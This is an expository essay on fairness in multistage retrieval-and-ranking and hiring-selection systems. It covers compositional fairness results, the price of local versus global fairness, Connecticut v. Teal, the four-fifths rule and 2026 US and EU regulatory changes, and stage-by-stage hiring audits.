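Otherwise the first stage has to give similar people similar chances of being selected and place them in groups with similar members. One method gives each person a weight, with similar weights for similar people, and selects each person independently with probability equal to their weight. If at least k people are selected, it picks k of them at random, and if fewer are, it starts again. Under mild conditions, this keeps the final outcome fair for any second stage whose results change little when one group member is swapped for a similar one.

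An ordinary top-K cut doesn't meet the starting requirement of individual fairness, because two almost equal listings can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this problem with hard cutoffs and leave rankings for future work. Their guarantees would apply only to a retrieval stage that chose candidates partly at random.

### Scores that multiply into an unfair order

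*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes from Dwork and Ilvento's results that analysts must look for bias in a system "as a whole, not by pieces". Work at Google suggests that checking the pieces is still useful when they are predictions inside a ranking model.

*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example of a failure, in which a bookshop ranks books by the chance of a click multiplied by the expected rating after a click. Two of the books are by non-white authors and two are by white authors.

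| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Sorting by either prediction puts a non-white author's book first, the white authors' books second and third, and the other non-white author's book last. Wang and colleagues count this as equal exposure, which is right if the top two places get the same attention as each other and so do the bottom two. Multiplying the two predictions puts both white authors' books on top, and with the usual logarithmic weights, this reduces the non-white authors' share of exposure from 56% to 36%.

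Multiplying the two predictions favours items that do moderately well on both over those that do very well on one and badly on the other. A weighted sum, which X and Instagram use, can also produce an unfair ranking. In this example, the two predictions add up to 0.5 for all four books. But suppose the white authors' books had click chances of 0.30 and 0.35 and ratings of 0.35 and 0.30. Each prediction would still put the groups in the same order, but the sums would be 0.65 for the white authors' books and 0.5 for the others.

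Wang and colleagues prove that fairness does carry over under a symmetry condition. They take the logarithm of every score, which turns multiplication into addition, and assume two things:

- For each prediction, the two groups have the same median log score.
- Each group's log scores are spread symmetrically around the median, and so are the sums of the two log scores.

The combined scores then have the same median in both groups. Medians usually don't add up the way means always do, but in a symmetric distribution the median equals the mean. The four books don't meet the assumptions. On the log scale, the midpoint of either prediction corresponds to 0.20 for the non-white authors' books and 0.24 for the white authors'.

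Equal medians are a weak kind of fairness. Each group has the same share of its members in the top half of the list, but one group could still hold most of the first ten places.

One test used artificial data in which each group had 1,000 items with two scores, and one group scored higher on both. The researchers measured the difference between the groups' shares of exposure before and after correcting the scores.

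| Scores corrected | Gap, independent scores | Gap, one group's scores negatively related |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.528 | 0.540 |
| First only | 0.487 | 0.521 |
| Second only | 0.371 | 0.464 |
| Both | −0.037 | 0.252 |

When the two scores were independent, correcting both removed the gap. When one group's items tended to do well on one score and badly on the other, nearly half of the gap remained. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of symmetry, but it can probably be explained more simply: that group's products bunch in the middle of the list, so the other group takes the top places even if the medians match.

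A lighter correction, which gave the two groups the same mean and spread on each score, did even worse in this second case. Correcting both scores left a gap of 0.390, compared with 0.231 or 0.153 when only one was corrected.

### Finding out which prediction to fix

Because the theory gives no general guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose testing each system with its own data before retraining anything. They call this counterfactual testing:

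1. Take a log of items with every prediction the system made for them.
2. For one prediction, sort each group's items by score. Give each item in the second group the score of the item in the same position in the first group, so that both groups have the same set of scores.
3. Multiply the predictions again and re-rank the items.
4. Measure the gap in the new ranking, and repeat for the other predictions and for combinations of them.

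This needs group labels only for the logged items. It can also reveal when two predictions are biased in opposite directions, so that fixing only one would make the ranking less fair.

They first tried it on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 people. They ranked them by the product of credit amount, age, number of existing credits at the bank, and number of dependants. Men got 61% of the exposure and women 39%, a gap of 0.216. Correcting one factor reduced the gap to between 0.170 and 0.197, and correcting all four reduced it to 0.071. Most of the factors were roughly symmetric, which fits the theorem. But the researchers made up this formula for the test, and no lender has to rank people that way.

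The more useful test was on a large production recommender that combines predicted clicks with two predictions of user satisfaction. The system ranked clicked items from one group above unclicked items from the other 59% of the time, and 74% of the time with the groups reversed, a gap in pairwise accuracy of 0.155. The table compares the test's predictions with the results after the team retrained the models with a fairness penalty.

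| Prediction corrected | Gap in the simulated test | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction, first measure | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction, second measure | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

As the simulation predicted, correcting all three models nearly closed the gap, even though each was corrected separately. But the simulation ranked the second satisfaction measure as the least useful one to fix, and after retraining it was the most useful. The two tests used slightly different data, which may explain some of the difference, but a team that used the simulation to choose a single model to fix would have chosen the wrong one.

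Wang and colleagues found that most of the predictions in this system were correlated with one another, which makes it easier for fairness to carry over to the whole system. Predictions in other recommenders are plausibly correlated too, because items that people click on also tend to satisfy them. A system that multiplies predicted clicks by a quality score designed to counteract clickbait might behave more like the example of the four books.

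### Why this does not extend to a cut

The good results at Google are about items that already have every score. A cut breaks the argument in two places.

First, the proof does not apply when a cut removes listings. A cut in effect multiplies a listing's ranking score by 1 if the listing passes and by 0 if it does not. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a group that loses any listings at the cut has no finite mean log score, and the theorem's assumptions no longer make sense.

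The failures do carry over, however. Suppose the bookshop keeps the two books most likely to be clicked, one by a non-white author (0.4) and one by a white author (0.3), then shows the one with the higher expected rating. That is the white author's book (0.2 against 0.1). The shop also shows a white author's book if it cuts by rating and then chooses by clicks. Yet each stage is balanced when it ranks all four books.

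Counterfactual testing also needs every prediction for every item, but the ranking model never scored the listings that retrieval missed. For a small sample of requests, the shop could retrieve 5,000 listings instead of 500 and run the ranking model on all of them. It could then replace the small sellers' retrieval scores with those of equally placed large sellers, apply the usual cut of 500 and see the resulting final page. This would take ten times as much ranking work for each sampled request. It would still miss relevant listings beyond the 5,000th, and the ranking model's scores might be wrong for listings it has never processed before.

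### Users who want different things

The results so far concern fairness to items. A system with fair parts can also serve one group of users worse than another. In *From Models to Systems*, Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2025) define fairness by the benefit each user group gets from the final list, which they calculate as a weighted sum of predicted actions. Real platforms rank by a similar sum, but usually with the same weights for everybody.

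In the earlier example of a weighted sum, listing A has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a purchase, and listing B has 6% and 2%. Suppose browsers value a click and a purchase at 1 each, while buyers value a click at 1 and a purchase at 10.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To browsers | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| To buyers | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Shop's score, with a purchase weight of 3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

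The shop puts A first for everyone, so buyers get 23% less than they could have. Raising the purchase weight above 4 puts B first, and then browsers get 27% less. The predictions are perfectly accurate for both groups, so an audit of the prediction models would find no fault. *From Models to Systems* includes a theorem about this gap, which comes from using the same weights for groups with different preferences.

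Such comparisons also need a common scale. With A in first place, browsers get their best option and buyers do not, yet browsers look disadvantaged in the raw totals because they get 0.11 and buyers get 0.20.

Another theorem links the gap in benefit between user groups to poor retrieval. The idea is sound, because no ranking can give a group more benefit than its candidates allow. But the proof puts an upper bound on each group's benefit and subtracts one bound from the other, which isn't valid because the difference between two upper bounds is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the gap. If one group's benefit is at most 10 and the other's is at most 6, the bounds differ by 4, but the true benefits could be 10 and 1, a gap of 9, or 5 and 5, no gap.

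A platform can put a lower bound on the gap between two groups by measuring the benefit the first group actually gets and bounding only the most that the second group could get from its candidates. If the first group gets a benefit of 9 and the second group's candidates allow at most 6, the gap is at least 3. The difference between the two groups' upper bounds would equal the actual gap if the ranking stage gave each group the most that its candidates allowed, but a ranking stage that uses one set of weights for everyone often can't.

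The theorem's measure of retrieval quality also doesn't weight actions by how much a group values them. If the shop added the probabilities without weights, A would score 0.11 and B 0.08. A retrieval stage that found A and missed B would score higher than one that found B and missed A, although buyers would be worse off. The shop would need a separate measure for each group, using that group's weights.

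Hsu and colleagues suggest tuning the system on its final results instead of correcting each model. Sorting and cutting make those results jump, which hampers ordinary training, so they use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive:

1. The platform tries a few settings, such as different ranking weights, and records the total benefit to users and the gap between groups for each.
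2. A statistical model estimates the results of settings that the platform hasn't tried and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. The platform tries the setting that looks most promising, either because the estimate is good or because it is very uncertain.
4. It adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

For the shop, this method could find a purchase weight that splits the loss between browsers and buyers across thousands of requests, because the weight at which two listings swap places varies by request. The method becomes harder to use as the number of settings grows, so it suits a dozen weights better than a model's millions of parameters.

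The researchers tested the method on four datasets, but they simulated the user groups' preferences. The tests can therefore show whether the optimiser finds a better balance once the preferences are known, but not how large such gaps are on real platforms. A platform would have to estimate the preferences first, and its click data are a poor guide because the current weights determine what users can click on.

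## Requirements on each stage or on the final result

Hsu and colleagues tune a system on its final results, so individual stages can treat groups unequally as long as the final list is fair. A company could instead require every stage to be fair. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) compare the two approaches in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*. They call a requirement on the final result global fairness and a requirement on every stage local fairness.

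### Two definitions

Their model is a process that narrows a set of candidates in stages, with a limit on how many can pass each one. The first stage has only some information about each candidate, and every later stage has more about those who remain. A firm that reads CVs and then holds interviews works this way, and so does the shop, whose ranking model reads listings that retrieval has compared only as vectors.

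The process is globally fair if members of both groups have the same chance of ending up in the final selection:

P(selected at the end | group 1) = P(selected at the end | group 2)

It is locally fair if, at every stage, members of both groups who have got that far have the same chance of passing:

P(pass stage i | passed stage i − 1, group 1) = P(pass stage i | passed stage i − 1, group 2)

Either definition can cover all candidates or only the qualified ones. If the shop counts only relevant listings, local fairness at retrieval means equal recall for each group.

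In case A, where retrieval found 54 of the large sellers' 60 relevant listings but only 10 of the small sellers' 40, the shop could still show six relevant listings from large sellers and four from small ones:

| | Large sellers | Small sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant listings in the pool | 60 | 40 |
| Share that passes retrieval | 90% | 25% |
| Share of those that reaches the page | 11% | 40% |
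| Share of all relevant listings shown | 10% | 10% |

This page is globally fair but not locally fair, because the ranking stage offsets the imbalance from retrieval. A locally fair system is also globally fair, because if both groups have equal chances at every stage, the products of those chances are equal too. Two stages that each look fair when tested on the whole pool can still produce an unfair result together. Local fairness avoids this problem because the ranking stage is tested only on the listings that reached it.

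### The price of local fairness

Local fairness is the stricter rule, so it can never produce a better selection than global fairness alone. Emelianov and colleagues measure quality by precision, the share of selected candidates who are good, and define

price of local fairness = best precision with global fairness ÷ best precision with local fairness

A price of 1 means that the stricter rule loses nothing.

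Suppose a firm has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and 100 of each are strong. It can interview 200 people and hire 100. The firm can tell from CVs exactly which men are strong, but CVs give it no information about which women are. Interviewing an applicant shows with certainty whether they are strong. Both rules require the firm to hire 50 men and 50 women.

| | Only the final result must be fair | Both stages must be fair |
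|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 50 | 100 |
| Women interviewed | 150 | 100 |
| Strong men hired | 50 | 50 |
| Strong women hired | 30 | 20 |
| Precision | 80% | 70% |

The ratio is 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. Under the local rule, the firm interviews 50 men it has no jobs for and misses the chance to find ten more strong women.

The price of local fairness can't exceed 1 divided by the share of good candidates in the pool, because picking candidates at random is always locally fair and has a precision equal to that share. It also can't exceed 1 divided by the share of candidates finally selected, which is 3.33 if the process selects 30%. For the shop, with 100 relevant listings in a million, the first limit is 10,000, which is too high to be useful.

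The definitions also imply that the price is 1 at two extremes. If the first stage passes everyone, it passes both groups at the same rate. If it passes only as many candidates as the final selection needs, the last stage cannot remove anyone, so the final result is fair only if the first stage is. The price can differ from 1 only between these extremes, where a later stage can correct a gap left by an earlier one.

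The shop's price could still be 1, because its page has only ten places. If retrieval found half of each group's relevant listings, the ranking stage would have 30 from large sellers and 20 from small ones, more than enough to fill the page.

Emelianov and colleagues computed the best selections under both rules for three public datasets, about income, criminal reoffending and credit. They reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no features and tried different combinations, with two features available at the first stage, two more at the second, and a fifth, such as sex, defining the groups. In the main results, the process had selected 30% of candidates by the end.

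In the worst cases, precision was 1.6 times as high under global fairness as under local fairness, which means that local fairness lowered precision by 37.5%. (The paper reports this as a 60% loss, measured relative to the locally fair precision.) But when only the final result had to be fair, the groups' pass rates at the first stage differed by up to 60 percentage points.

When candidates' group membership was available from the start, local fairness usually reduced precision only slightly, probably because the system could pick the best candidates within each group. But the global rule then tended to produce a large gap in how the groups were treated at the first stage. When group membership was available only at the second stage, local fairness reduced precision more, and the first-stage gap under the global rule was smaller. In most cases at least one of the precision loss and the first-stage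 gap was small, though in some both were large.

Equal group recall might therefore worsen the shop's results only a little, since the shop knows its sellers' sizes at retrieval. It might worsen results more for a search engine that has no group labels until later. This evidence is indirect because the model assumes exact knowledge of how features relate to quality and covers which candidates are selected but not their order. Also, none of the datasets came from a search system.

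### The case for each rule

The main argument for constraining only the final result is that early stages have the least information. Retrieval compares vectors, and a designer who must equalise its pass rates across groups may have to pass poor candidates. If the constraint applies only to the final page, the designer can correct a gap at the ranking stage, where the model takes the listings themselves as input. Buyers see only that page, and sellers earn money only from it, so its fairness matters most to both.

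The argument against it is that the repair helps different people from those the early stage harmed. In case A, the 30 relevant small-seller listings that retrieval missed gain nothing when ten others receive extra exposure. The repair also depends on the ranking stage continuing to favour small sellers, so the old gap can reappear on the page if the shop later replaces its ranking model. In case B, there were too few candidates for a full repair.

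A rule on each stage addresses the harm where it happens, but it still applies to group averages. In case A, the shop could equalise recall by dropping 39 of the large sellers' relevant listings, which would leave both groups at 25% and help no small seller. To protect individuals, a rule also has to take into account whether there was a good reason for cutting them.

### Connecticut v. Teal

The US Supreme Court faced this choice in 1982. In December 1978, Connecticut gave a written exam to employees who wanted permanent posts as welfare supervisors. Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed, and the state dropped them from consideration. They sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people who had passed, using what the appeals court called an affirmative-action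 programme.

The promotion figures below come from the opinion, as published by FindLaw. The number of white employees who passed comes from the oral argument before the Supreme Court.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
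| Promoted, as a share of those who took the exam | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The Court rejected, by five votes to four, the state's argument that nobody had a case because the final result favoured Black candidates. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects "any individual", and that an employer can't tell someone they have not been wronged because it promoted other people of the same race. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 of them would have stayed in the running instead of 26, and the 11 promotions did not help those who had been eliminated.

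The Court did not rule that the exam was illegal. Connecticut could still defend it by showing that it measured skills the job required.

Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, pointed out that the employees had used group figures to prove their case, and argued that the state should be able to answer with its own. He had identified a limit of the ruling, which protects individuals from an unjustified stage only when that stage excludes their group disproportionately. If the exam had been irrelevant to the job but both groups had passed at the same rate, someone who failed it would have had no claim of this kind.

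The majority called the exam a pass-fail barrier, and a candidate cut in a hiring system looks much like one.

### The four-fifths rule and US policy in 2026

The standard test for a disproportionate stage is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the guidelines with three other federal agencies in 1978. Under the rule, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate of any group. The exam in *Teal* failed with a ratio of 0.68. If the shop's relevant listings were job applicants, the ratio in case A would be 0.28 at retrieval and 1 on the finished page.

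In the Guidelines, the agencies said they would not usually act against one component of a selection process if the whole process had no adverse impact. They described this as a choice about which cases to pursue and said it did not settle the law, so an individual could still sue over the component.

In 2026 the US government turned against disparate impact, the legal idea behind the rule that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII.

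According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, the opinion also presumes that selection procedures are job-related. But in *Teal*, the state had to show that its exam was job-related. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has treated the disparate-impact provisions as enforceable for years, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

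Federal agencies have been withdrawing their rules one at a time:

- The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
- The federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations on July 31. Agencies must still use job-related procedures, and NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the effect on private employers as limited.
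- The EEOC voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC sent a proposed withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's schedule projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines.

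Neither the opinion nor these withdrawals can repeal Title VII or overrule *Teal*, so applicants can still sue, but they will have less help from federal agencies. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law is still one of the few tools for holding employers to account when automated screening goes wrong.

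### Laws that reach particular stages

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers a single component of hiring. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum for this ratio.

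The auditor does not have to examine the rest of the hiring process. The city's rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so an audit does not cover a tool that searches a database of CVs for people to approach. Compliance looks weak. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study of 391 employers, which found that only 5% had posted an audit and that 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish, so the 96% is poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

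The EU's Digital Markets Act also covers stages before ranking. It forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from favouring their own products and services over similar ones from other companies "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". Crawling is fetching pages from the web, and indexing is storing them so that a search can find them. A gatekeeper would therefore break the rule if its search engine ranked a rival's pages fairly but deliberately left most of them out of its index.

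The Act does not mention the candidate cut, which comes between indexing and ranking. A platform that used the cut to remove rivals would probably still break the rule, because the Act's preamble extends the ban to measures with an equivalent effect. The ban has applied to the first gatekeepers, including Google, since March 2024. It bars platforms from favoring their own products over those of other businesses, but doesn't protect small sellers from large ones or one group of job applicants from another.

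The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to monitor them after release. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the deadline for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. European discrimination law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts decide case by case whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether it has an objective justification.

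### Audits of hiring, stage by stage

The August 2026 audit of Barcelona Activa in *Applied and Filtered* shows how much a balanced total can hide. It covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting stage was less even:

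| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The agency shortlisted 5.8% of candidates from other EU countries and 10.3% of Spanish candidates. It shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, about a third of the rate for men, but there were only 285 of them. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce and did not appear in the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

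The audit can't establish what caused any of these gaps. The data don't include candidates' qualifications, and 24% of records have no gender. The search software lets staff filter by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record which filters or keywords they used for any vacancy. The gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor's conclusion would have depended on the year audited.

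Testers can avoid some of these problems by using invented candidates. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had language models write CVs without personal details, then produce nine versions of each with the same qualifications but different combinations of sex, age, home location, languages and disability. An embedding model ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs. Of 90 checks, 86 passed and four were borderline.

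These results are less reassuring than they seem. Seven of the 90 checks compared the original CVs with themselves, so they could not fail. Changing the personal details also replaced 8% to 16% of the people in the top ten, which the researchers counted as a pass because at least 80% stayed.

The larger problem is that Yashwant and colleagues ranked each version only against CVs of the same version. If the software had taken the same number of points off every older woman's CV, the order of those CVs would not have changed, and the ranking checks would have missed the deduction. Only the check on average scores could have detected it, and those averages rose slightly for all nine versions. The software also scored every CV, so there was no earlier cut to test.

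He and colleagues propose measuring each part of the process separately:

| Stage | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Pool diversity | A group's share of all applicants |
| Ranking | Group exposure | A group's share of recruiters' expected attention |
| Ranking | Skew@k | A group's share of the top k, minus its share of applicants |
| Decision | Demographic parity | Each group's rate of success |
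| Decision | Equal opportunity | Each group's rate of success among qualified applicants |

If 40% of applicants are women and three of the top ten are, skew@10 is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

These measures need data such as ethnicity or health, which European law generally stops employers from collecting. In the proposed system, a trusted third party asks applicants for the data and splits each answer into two numbers. If the code for an applicant's group is 1, the third party might draw the random number 7, give the employer 8 and keep −7. Neither number reveals the answer on its own, but software can combine them to calculate group totals without showing either side the individual values.

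InfoJobs, a Spanish job site, tried the system on 1.78 million applications for 8,429 jobs, and the calculation took 46 minutes. The trial used only age and gender, and InfoJobs itself acted as the third party. He and colleagues report that the system works, but they don't report whether the site's hiring was fair.

The measures can also miss unfairness in two ways. At this scale nobody can check by hand who is qualified, so He and colleagues expect companies to rely on the algorithm's own matching scores. If those scores are too low for older applicants, fewer of them count as qualified, and equal opportunity can look satisfied when it isn't. The measures also cover only people who applied. A job site's own retrieval stage affects who sees an advert, and the data leave out anyone who never saw it.

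### What an auditor can't learn without the candidate set

Suppose an auditor has only the finished list that a job site gave a recruiter, with nine men and one woman. The list could have come from either of two sets of 500 candidates:

| | 50 women and 450 men | 250 women and 250 men |
|---|---|---|
| Women who reach the list | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |
| Men who reach the list | 9 of 450 (2%) | 9 of 250 (3.6%) |

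With the first set, the ranking stage treated men and women alike, and any unfairness arose earlier. With the second, it passed men at nine times the rate of women. The site would need to look at retrieval in the first case and at the ranking model in the second. The auditor can't tell from the finished list which case applies, whether a fairer list was possible, or which candidates were left out.

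A fair-looking list is just as hard to interpret. An auditor in Connecticut who saw only the promotion figures would have found that Black candidates were promoted at a higher rate than white candidates, but would not have known that the exam had excluded nearly half of the Black candidates.

Outsiders can submit pairs of invented profiles that differ in one detail and see which one appears in the results. This can reveal unequal treatment, but not the stage at which it happens.

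Logging everyone retrieved for each search would make it possible to measure how the ranking stage treated each group, but not how many qualified people retrieval missed. The log would take little storage. At eight bytes per item, the shop's 500 candidates use 4 kilobytes per request, so logging 1% of its 10,000 requests a second would produce about 35 gigabytes a day.
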